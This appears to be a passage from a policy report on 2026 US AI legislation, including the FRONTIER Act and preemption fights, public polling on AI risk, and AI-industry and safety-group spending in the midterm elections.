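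The draft would require companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that had trained a frontier model to publish a safety plan and, before releasing a model, disclose what risks they had assessed. Licensed auditors with full access to records and staff would check the companies every six months, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Penalties could reach $1 million per violation per day, compared with SB 53's limit of $1 million per violation. The draft would also give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal office that tests AI models, $100 million a year for three years.

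Bullock thinks the power to write detailed rules mattered more than any of this. Under SB 53 nobody can make xAI publish a better framework, whereas the draft let the Commerce Department set a minimum standard for frameworks. Illinois requires audits, but the company being audited chooses and pays the auditor, so auditors will compete to be the least demanding. Under the draft, federal officials could have written rules on conflicts of interest and taken away a lax auditor's licence. He also criticises the draft for protecting whistleblowers only if they reported a breach of federal law, and for leaving it unclear what would happen if an auditor found a company's precautions inadequate.

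The clause would bar states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. States could still enforce general laws, such as those on consumer protection, and rules on how people use a model after its release. Some readers thought the clause covered only the three state laws on frontier AI. Bullock says most of the safety community would have backed or at least tolerated a trade that gave up only those laws, but he doubts that courts would have read the clause so narrowly.

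Bullock bases his reasoning on how judges have treated similar clauses. Federal law stops states from regulating how slaughterhouses operate. California tried to get around this by banning the sale of meat from inhumanely treated pigs, but the Supreme Court struck down the ban because it effectively regulated slaughterhouses. By the same logic, courts could strike down a state rule on chatbots for children if a company could obey it only by training its model differently. Bullock thinks parts of a Texas law against AI-made child abuse material would almost certainly have been preempted. *A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference*, a reply to his analysis, argues that preemption has become a "litmus test" and that people can't reach a deal when they disagree about what is being offered.

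Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) opposed the draft. Its president, Brad Carson, said that the draft turned today's floor for state laws into "a federal ceiling". ARI also rejected the division between development and deployment. Its paper *How the Great American AI Act Harms Workers, Children, and Civil Rights* (2026) argues that all the core safety work on a model happens during development, so a state confined to regulating use could not require anyone to fix a dangerous model. This is a serious objection, and Bullock's reading of the case law supports it.

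ARI's timing is harder to defend. It had helped launch a petition against Trahan's plans in May, and its advertisements began on Monday 1 June, three days before the draft came out. MacKenzie reports in *ARI Launches Massachusetts Ad Campaign Urging Rep. Trahan to Oppose Preemption* that they asked her constituents to phone her in opposition. Trahan had already announced that her bill would override state laws, so ARI knew the main thing it disliked, but it was not weighing that against the safety measures in the published text.

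Leicht argues that this was a mistake and sees two bets behind the campaign. The groups assumed that rising public concern would bring them a better offer later, and they had tied themselves to the broad alliance that beat the moratorium. Most of that alliance, including unions and child-safety groups, would never give up state laws in return for rules on catastrophic risk. Leicht does not call either bet unreasonable, but thinks the campaign may have scared off co-sponsors.

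Carson answered that Congress could pass safeguards without preempting state laws, and the organisations that signed Demand Progress' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026) argued the same. They are right in principle, but Trahan needed a Republican partner in a Republican House, and Obernolte wanted preemption. She told Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, that she would preempt state laws only in return for the strongest possible federal standard, and that she had insisted on an expiry date so that Congress would have to revisit the matter.

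In late July, Trahan and Obernolte introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act. Trahan published an outline of further changes on 19 November.

| | June draft | FRONTIER Act, July | Trahan's outline, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| State laws | No rules on developing models for three years | No new state duties on developers in frontier-risk disclosure, audits or incident reporting | Stronger state laws survive |
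| Audits | Every six months | Yearly, plus continuous checks on the largest companies | Adds audits of AI systems that help to build new models |
| Power to stop a model | No clear power to act on a bad audit | Commerce Secretary may suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk | Full text not yet public |

The July bill came close to the trade that Bullock had said the safety community would accept. It protected state laws on children outright, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. Americans for Responsible Innovation called the bill an improvement but still wanted changes. It objected that companies themselves would decide whether a risky model's benefits justified releasing it.

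ARI bet on getting a better offer, and so far it has one, at least on paper. That doesn't show that ARI caused the improvement, and the four questions apply to its successes too. The AFL-CIO, America's main union federation, and the House Democrats' own AI commission had both objected to the June draft. The commission's statement, *House AI Commission on AI Discussion Draft* (2026), said the draft did not meet "the enormity of the moment". In addition, 203 state lawmakers signed a letter against its preemption clause. By November, Democrats had won both houses of Congress, which gave Trahan much less reason to offer concessions.

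There is also some evidence against Leicht's fear of deterrence. Three of the four House members who had publicly backed the June draft, two of them Republicans, went on to sponsor its successor, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act*. But nobody can count the politicians who decided not to get involved.

The drawback of waiting is that there is still no federal law. In June the Commerce Department used export controls to stop Anthropic from giving foreigners access to its Fable 5 model, which in practice meant withdrawing it from the public. Bullock argues that without legislation, officials will keep improvising like this. Since even Leicht thinks the June draft would probably have failed anyway, ARI's advertisements probably did little harm. If a worse accident happens before Congress passes a law, Leicht's complaint will look stronger.

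The bill is unlikely to pass this year. Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) reports that Obernolte hopes to pass the summer version before the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan may go ahead without him because he has not agreed to her changes.

### What the administration and the industry refused

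The Trump administration has mostly worked against binding rules. In December 2025 the president ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy under which federal law would override parts of laws like Colorado's. None of this is a statute. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil-liberties group, disputes that the president or the commission has the power to override state AI laws.

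In Utah, Republican state representative Doug Fiefia proposed safety plans and incident reports much like California's, and a House committee approved his bill without dissent. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the Utah Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to this "unfixable bill", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The letter was enough to stop the bill. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Fiefia told a panel in December that he would bring it back.

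On 29 September 2026, after the summer's breaches and Amodei's essay, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Safety groups have long wanted outside audits, but the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, which makes it close to the opposite of what they were asking Congress for.

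In the measures that became law, legislators kept the duties to publish plans and report incidents, which most of the industry could accept, but they or a governor removed nearly everything that might have stopped a company from releasing a model. Europe is a partial exception, because regulators there can restrict a model or order its withdrawal. The emergency power in the FRONTIER Act would be the first of its kind in American law, though the bill would make it the only way for federal officials to restrict a model over imminent catastrophic risk. Companies might welcome that limit after what happened to Fable 5.

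### The new Congress

The Congress that meets in January will have Democratic majorities in both houses and many members who want to act on AI. Lau and colleagues describe a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus with more than two dozen House members from both parties. They also report promises to investigate AI companies, Nvidia and the administration's chip exports. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become speaker, has not ruled out a special panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders oppose one because it would take work away from their committees.

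Tighter controls on chip sales to China may come even sooner. Leaders of both parties in the House have supported adding them to the annual defence bill. Groups linked to effective altruism or the rationalist community have argued for such controls for years, but the immediate push came from a scandal in November involving Nvidia's chief executive and the Commerce Department's handling of exports. If the controls pass, the groups can be credited with having the proposals ready, but not with winning the votes.

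The most detailed forecast comes from Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for 80,000 Hours. That charity is itself a linked group and wants people to work in AI policy, so it has an interest in portraying the next two years as decisive. Wiblin is nonetheless fairly pessimistic about legislation. He thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes needed to overcome a filibuster, which would take four Republicans if all 56 Democrats agreed. Overriding a veto would take at least 11 Republican senators and, with every member voting, about 31 Republicans in the House. He doubts a strong bill could attract that many.

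He expects progress by other routes:

- Congress could pass measures that already have support in both parties. He thinks protection against the theft of models is one, and perhaps incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers.
- It could put money for CAISI into a bill that the president can hardly refuse, such as the defence bill. Trump did veto a defence bill in 2020, but Congress overrode him.
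- Senators could question nominees about AI and block some of them.
- Committees could make company staff answer under oath about safety tests they have not published.

None of these would slow AI development, and Wiblin thinks a slowdown is necessary. He expects it to take another shock at least as alarming as the Hugging Face breach, and he urges people to draft good laws now so that they are ready when it comes. The history of SB 53 gives this advice some support. After Mythos alarmed members of Congress, Trahan and Obernolte needed rules for frontier AI quickly, and they took part of their text from the California law.

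## Public opinion and the 2026 US elections

By late 2026, polls found that most Americans wanted AI regulated and developed more slowly. Groups linked to effective altruism and the rationalist community had advocated both for years. The polls alone don't show that these groups persuaded anyone, because people can want the same policies for different reasons and can arrive at those reasons without any campaign.

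### What Americans want and what they fear

Most Americans supported AI rules before the alarming events of 2026. In a Gallup survey published in September 2025, 80% of American adults said the government should maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development, according to Common Dreams' *'As Toxic as AIPAC'* (2026). Gallup's partner, the Special Competitive Studies Project, had little reason to exaggerate the demand for caution, since Eric Schmidt founded the think tank to keep America ahead of China in technology. After the November 2026 election, Wiblin also said that four in five people supported keeping safety rules, including almost 80% of Republicans. It is unclear whether he was quoting Gallup or a newer poll, but in either case the groups never had to win over a hostile public on regulation.

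Existential risk, the particular fear of effective altruists and rationalists, was a much less popular concern. In 2025 the Seismic Foundation, a non-profit that tries to make the public care more about AI's dangers, surveyed about 10,000 people in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Transformer reported that existential risk ranked last among worries about AI in every demographic group. The finding is more believable because Seismic presumably hoped for a different one.

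A year later the fear of extinction looked far more common. In September 2026 the Democratic pollster David Shor reported, in posts that Mowshowitz reproduces, that 64% of voters thought it very or somewhat likely that AI "could pose a threat to humanity's survival". That wording is easy to agree with, because someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in a hundred could still say that AI could pose a threat. More voters, 80%, thought AI was likely to cause widespread job losses within five to ten years.

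Shor's finding is compatible with Seismic's. He reported how many people thought each danger likely, whereas Seismic ranked the dangers against each other. A person can believe that AI might kill everyone and still worry more about their job. None of the autumn polls described here repeated Seismic's ranking, so they don't show whether extinction still ranks last.

Polls also found support for drastic measures. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, cited a survey by the progressive think tank Data for Progress in which about 70% of Americans backed an immediate ban on artificial superintelligence and about 25% opposed one (WYSO's *Texas Rep. Greg Casar discusses bill to temporarily pause advanced AI development* (2026)). Casar was about to introduce such a ban. Many respondents had probably given superintelligence little thought, and answers on unfamiliar subjects depend heavily on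 how the pollster describes the choice. Mowshowitz also quotes a post by the betting site Polymarket that nearly eight in ten Americans favoured slowing or stopping AI development, though the post doesn't name the pollster. He would welcome such a result, but he doubted that the full shift would remain after adjusting for how little the issue mattered to most people.

According to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV Profit, two-thirds of voters in the NBC exit poll on Election Day said AI would do society more harm than good, though they did not have to specify which harm they had in mind.

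### How much AI weighed with voters

Salience is how much an issue matters to voters compared with other issues, not what they think about it. Two figures from autumn 2026 seem to conflict on the salience of AI. In September Shor ranked 39 issues by their importance to voters, and AI came 22nd, roughly level with crime. In November 56% of voters in the NBC exit poll called data centres a "crucial" (23%) or "major" (33%) factor in their vote for Congress, according to Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers*.

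Both can be right, because the exit poll let voters call as many issues crucial or major as they liked. Hindustan Times' *Five takeaways from Democrats’ stunning midterm blowout* (2026) reports that roughly nine in ten did so for the cost of living, and CBS News (2026) found about the same proportion for government corruption. An issue that 56% of voters called crucial or major would have ranked 22nd if 21 others had scored between 57% and 90%. When voters had to choose a single most important issue, the economy came first and the state of democracy second.

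The two questions may not have covered the same subject either. Shor ranked AI, whereas Nazzaro and Frazin describe the exit-poll question as about data centres, and The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* describes it as covering AI and data centres together. In either case, someone who cared only about electricity bills could have answered "crucial". The exit poll also came about two months later, after a campaign in which many candidates talked about data centres.

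CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reported that AI data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, though not the most important one. The NBC and CBS figures most likely come from the same interviews, because the Hindustan Times describes a single poll of more than 79,000 registered voters for the Associated Press and all the big television networks. A Marquette poll in Wisconsin before the election found strong opposition to data centres, but voters ranked them below the cost of living, immigration and the economy.

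Wiblin thinks AI was "maybe the fourth or fifth" biggest driver of the backlash against Republicans. He gives no figures, and his estimate looks too high given Shor's ranking, unless AI became much more important to voters during October or they counted their electricity bills as an AI issue.

### What drove the shift

Opposition to data centres grew first and has the least to do with the linked groups. Fortune (2025) reported that the issue seemed to have resonated in the November 2025 state elections, and that only 44% of Americans would welcome a data centre nearby. PBS's *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms* reported that opposition in the Annenberg centre's polls rose from 49% early in 2026 to 61% that summer.

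*Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (Talking Points Memo, 2026) describes an August 2026 survey of a nationally representative sample of 1,000 adults. It found that 65% opposed data centres in their communities, including 52% of Republicans. Asked to explain their views in their own words, 28% of respondents mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% the cost of utilities. Another 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI or the industry, including one who wanted AI "proven safe" before companies deployed it on a large scale. Only this 13% gave answers resembling the concerns of AI safety advocates, and distrusting an industry is very different from fearing extinction.

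Fear of job losses was also widespread before the autumn. In a June poll for the campaign group Working Families Power, 73% of working-class voters said they worried AI would lead to job losses, according to Common Dreams. People can form that worry from news of layoffs, or from chief executives who boast about replacing staff, without being influenced by effective altruists.

The groups have a better claim to credit for what happened in September. Shor found that AI's salience had risen as much in one week as in the whole of the previous year, which had included the publication of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, months of paid work by influencers and the Hugging Face breach. That week appears to have followed Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic.

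Before Coxon's thread, the backlash against AI had focused on jobs, deepfakes, power bills and data centres, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Coxon put extinction at the centre of the story, and Anthropic's head of alignment science then publicly put the odds of AI killing humanity within a decade at over 10%. Safety advocates had helped to launch the thread, and people in their circle had developed its argument over two decades. But Coxon had just left a job building the technology, which gave readers a reason to believe him that no advocacy group could offer.

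The groups probably did little to make people dislike data centres but more to shape the explanation that was already available when insiders raised the alarm. The July breach probably helped too, by providing a recent example to support that explanation.

### Experiments on talk of extinction

Experiments can separate the effect of a message from that of other news. The most relevant ones test whether talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI already causes, as academics complained to Politico in 2023.

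In 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, published *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, which reports three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society (such as bias) or emphasised its benefits. They then answered questions about both catastrophic and immediate dangers.

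Headlines about catastrophe made participants more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms. Participants worried much more about immediate harms regardless of which headlines they had read.

This is good evidence that one worry doesn't reduce the other, at least just after people read a headline. An experiment on voters can't show how legislators use their limited time, so it doesn't settle Suresh Venkatasubramanian's version of the complaint. But by 2026, events had made Congress more interested in the subject than he expected.

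The experiments also suggest that the groups could have raised concern about extinction just by exposing people to their message. They don't show how long the effect lasts, or whether readers who become more worried will vote or march. Social Change Lab's finding that extinction mobilises people poorly and AI's low place in Shor's ranking both suggest that many won't.

### A congressman and a book

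A group can also influence policy by persuading one powerful person. Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, may be an example. Mowshowitz writes that Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* directly convinced Casar of existential risk, and that this prepared him to react to the Hugging Face breach and Coxon's resignation. Mowshowitz's account is second-hand, and he presents it as proof that Yudkowsky's methods work.

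Casar's public statements are consistent with it. In August 2026 he urged Democrats to refuse the AI industry's money, and he introduced a bill to tax AI companies and spend the proceeds on jobs for people they displaced. On 14 September, six days after Coxon resigned, he described superintelligence to NPR as something like a superweapon that people could not control or turn off. He said he and Senator Bernie Sanders would introduce a bill to ban it. The next day he told a Future of Life Institute event that "no one can win the AI arms race" (Common Dreams' *'End the AI Arms Race,' Casar Says at Pro-Human Assembly* (2026)).

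Much of this resembles the book, which also argues that nobody could control such a system and that governments should stop the race by treaty. But Casar could have got the same ideas from Sanders, who had met both authors in February. The timing suggests that the book may have shaped Casar's beliefs, and that the breach and the resignation gave him reason to act on them. He also kept his earlier concerns. When Casar, Ramirez and colleagues wrote to ask the Speaker of the House for hearings, they warned of a "much larger catastrophe" and then of unemployment on the scale of the Great Depression.

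Another member of Congress, Brad Sherman of California, held the book up at a hearing and recommended it. He had given a speech about the risks of superintelligence in 2007, so he was using the book to support a view he already held.

According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, a Substack account in the name of the man accused of attacking Sam Altman's house had also posted about the book. The same standard should apply to him and to Casar, and in neither case does reading the book prove that it caused what followed.

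Soares found legislators easier to reach after Coxon resigned. Mowshowitz quotes his account of a meeting in Washington that he had arranged with one representative. About six came through the room, asking how much time was left and what they should do. Soares had been making his argument for years, but he thought this was the first time they had asked.

### The crypto model

The AI industry prepared for the midterms by copying cryptocurrency firms. In 2024 the crypto super PAC Fairshake and its affiliates put $133 million into congressional races, and the candidates they backed won 52 of the 61 races in which the groups spent at least $100,000. According to the Los Angeles Times, Doug Calidas of Americans for Responsible Innovation said politicians in both parties were scared AI companies would do the same. A super PAC of this kind gains most when its spending against some candidates deters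 others from opposing it.

Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with one arm for Democrats, Think Big, and another for Republicans, American Mission. It wanted a single national framework for AI, which in practice meant stopping states from enforcing their own laws. Like Fairshake, it planned to advertise on whatever issues mattered to local voters, even if the adverts never mentioned AI. In Texas, its adverts called Chris Gober, one of the first candidates it backed, a "MAGA warrior" who would lower everyday costs. A win by a candidate promoted this way does not show what voters think about AI.

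Brad Carson and Chris Stewart, a Republican former congressman, started Public First a few months later to oppose it. The group includes a non-profit, Public First Action, and super PACs for candidates of each party. Scripps News (2026) found that half of the non-profit's money came from Anthropic. According to an Intercept report summarised by HR NEWS (2026), Anthropic gave money on condition that it not be spent on elections.

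### The Alex Bores primary

Both networks spent heavily on the Democratic primary for the Manhattan seat of Jerry Nadler, who was retiring from New York's 12th district. The candidates included Alex Bores, the state assemblyman who had written the RAISE Act. Leading the Future named Bores as its first target.

Think Big's adverts against Bores were about immigration. Bores had once worked at Palantir, which supplies Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), and Think Big's mailings and texts told voters to "Reject Bores' hypocrisy on ICE". Bores said the adverts were false because he had left Palantir over its work for ICE. He also pointed out that Joe Lonsdale, a Palantir co-founder who supported the administration's border policy, had donated to Leading the Future.

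People at Anthropic were helping Bores before Public First's money arrived. By February the company's employees had given him $168,500. A super PAC called Dream NYC, whose only donor in 2025 was an Anthropic researcher, also supported him.

Leading the Future's network spent about $8.2 million against Bores. Public First's network spent about $13.2 million supporting him, according to HR NEWS totals drawn from federal filings, or $15 million, according to Bloomberg. Bores's main rival, Micah Lasher, had endorsements from Nadler, Governor Kathy Hochul and former mayor Michael Bloomberg. A super PAC backed by the former mayor spent $10 million supporting Lasher.

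Lasher won on 23 June. With 85% of the vote counted, he had 39.1%, Bores had 35% and Jack Schlossberg had 11%.

Politico's *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) later described Bores as buried by Big Tech's money. That is misleading, because Public First outspent Leading the Future by at least $5 million. Outside spending was weighted against Bores only when the $10 million for Lasher is included, and that money came from outside the AI networks. The party establishment also backed Lasher, which could easily be worth four points in a primary.

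The attacks may not have hurt Bores. Many observers told the Intercept that the attacks had helped him by letting him run as the man the AI industry feared. Bores said that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI". He has an obvious reason to think so, but what others did after the primary suggests that winning also hurt the industry. OpenAI staff protested, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, dropped plans to give Leading the Future another $25 million. In mid-October the investor Ron Conway, the group's only named Democratic donor, said he would not give again.

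### Spending, wins and safe seats

Both networks cut their spending after the primaries. The Intercept's analysis of federal records found that they put $50.7 million into primaries and that only 5% of their direct spending went to contested general-election races. By 26 October, Public First had spent $1.1 million on general elections. Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million, and its network still had $34 million in the bank.

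Their records for the whole cycle look very different:

| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the midterms | Over $63 million, by its own count | At least $54 million |
| Candidates for Congress it backed | 17 | 48 |
| Elected | 10 | 41, with two races uncalled |
| Share elected at that count | 59% | 85% |

One of the uncalled races was for the Senate in Mississippi, where Leading the Future had backed the Republican Cindy Hyde-Smith. Wiblin later listed Mississippi among the Democrats' seats, so Hyde-Smith must have lost. Leading the Future's final total is therefore 41 or 42, depending on the other uncalled race.

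The spending figures are hard to reconcile with the federal records. The Intercept's totals for primaries and general elections add up to about $59 million for both networks combined by late October, but the table gives $117 million. A late burst of spending explains some of the difference. Some may also be issue advertising by the non-profit arms, which need not count as direct election spending. Public First's total comes from the group itself.

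The win rates are weak evidence of which side spent its money better. Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats, who nearly always win. Suppose that, without any help, 40 of its 48 candidates each had a 97% chance of winning and the other eight had an even chance. About 43 would then be expected to win even if Leading the Future had spent nothing, slightly more than actually won. These odds are invented, but they show how an 85% win rate could reflect no influence at all. Conversely, a group that backed ten long-shot candidates and saw three win would have a low win rate but might have changed the result in three seats.

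A fair test would add up each candidate's estimated chances of winning before the money arrived and compare the total with the number who won. It would also have to allow for the national swing. Democrats did far better than forecasters expected in 2026, so even without the money, Democratic candidates would have beaten their earlier odds and Republicans would have fallen short of theirs.

Spending on safe seats can still matter, because the party primary usually decides who holds them. Public First may have made a difference in North Carolina, where Valerie Foushee narrowly beat the progressive Nida Allam in March with the help of more than $1.6 million from one of its super PACs. But progressives in Congress are among the AI industry's harshest critics, so Allam might have voted for much the same AI rules as Foushee. Leading the Future spent over $1 million on each of two former members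 of Congress from Illinois, and only one of them, Melissa Bean, won her primary.

Its clearest failure came in South Carolina. Building the Future, a super PAC closely linked to it, spent $4.8 million in the final weeks, by Politico's count, to defend the Republican senator Darline Graham. She lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews in a state that Trump had carried by 18 points in 2024.

Even a winning candidate may not support the donor's policies. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on adverts for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who then backed state AI rules that the group's funders oppose. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of its main beneficiaries in the House, called for federal guardrails and said AI "could also destroy our kids".

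The industry now looks less likely to frighten legislators. Alex Jacquez of the progressive group Groundwork Collective told Bloomberg that members of Congress will fear voters more than pro-AI spending. Jacquez wants that to be true, but the behaviour of Donalds and McAdams supports his prediction. But Leading the Future has less to do than its opponents, because it only has to stop bills. Its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, reminded advocates after the election that regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate, so a few sympathetic senators may help his side more than a dozen new House members help Public First.

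### What the Democratic gains say about AI

Democrats won at least 250 House seats and 56 Senate seats, along with governorships in Texas and Georgia. Carson called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", and an analyst at the Amundi Investment Institute told Reuters the vote looked more like a referendum on AI than on Trump.

CBS News (2026) described the election as clearly a referendum on Trump, whose approval stood at 38% in early exit polls. Most voters thought that his tariffs had hurt the economy, that he had gone too far on immigration and that the war with Iran was a mistake. These results suggest that Republicans would have lost many seats even if no data centres had been built.

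Some Democrats campaigned hard on data centres. In Ohio Sherrod Brown attacked Senator Jon Husted over tax breaks for developers and won back a Senate seat, two years after Fairshake had spent $40 million to help unseat him. National Republican strategists had warned that data centres were an "anchor hanging around Husted's neck". In Texas Gina Hinojosa promised a moratorium on building data centres and beat Governor Greg Abbott, even though he had already turned against them and announced a halt to new permits. Hinojosa told voters that the halt was a pause in name only, so Abbott's defeat doesn't show whether a convincing change of mind would have helped him.

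The August survey in Talking Points Memo found that 48% of people who opposed data centres planned to vote Democratic for the House and 25% Republican. The link remained after the researchers controlled for party, ideology and demographics. This is some evidence that the issue affected how people voted, although voters who had already turned against Trump may have adopted their new side's view of data centres. CBS found that most Republicans also opposed having a data centre nearby and still voted mainly for Republican candidates.

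Local ballot measures are better evidence, because they let people vote on data centres separately from the parties. The Free Press Journal reports 41 measures to restrict construction in ten states. Voters sided against the industry on all of them except one in Harwood, North Dakota. Trackers differ on the exact count, but the pattern is clear. These votes were about noise, water, electricity and land, so they are weak evidence of what voters think about AI safety.

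The electoral evidence comes from a few individual races. Public First helped to elect Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 1047 and SB 53, and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who made his work on state AI laws central to his campaign. Colorado's law mainly concerns discrimination by automated systems, so Rutinel's victory suggests that congressional candidates can safely support AI regulation, but it is little evidence of how voters respond to warnings about extinction. Jon Ossoff mentioned extinction after winning decisively in Georgia. He accused tech titans of building bunkers while they warned that their own creation could end humanity, which made existential risk part of a complaint about billionaires.

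Most winners promised more modest policies. Two days after the election, Foushee, one of Public First's top beneficiaries, said she would regulate chatbots and demand transparency and technical standards for generative AI, all of which a voter could support without believing that AI might kill anyone.
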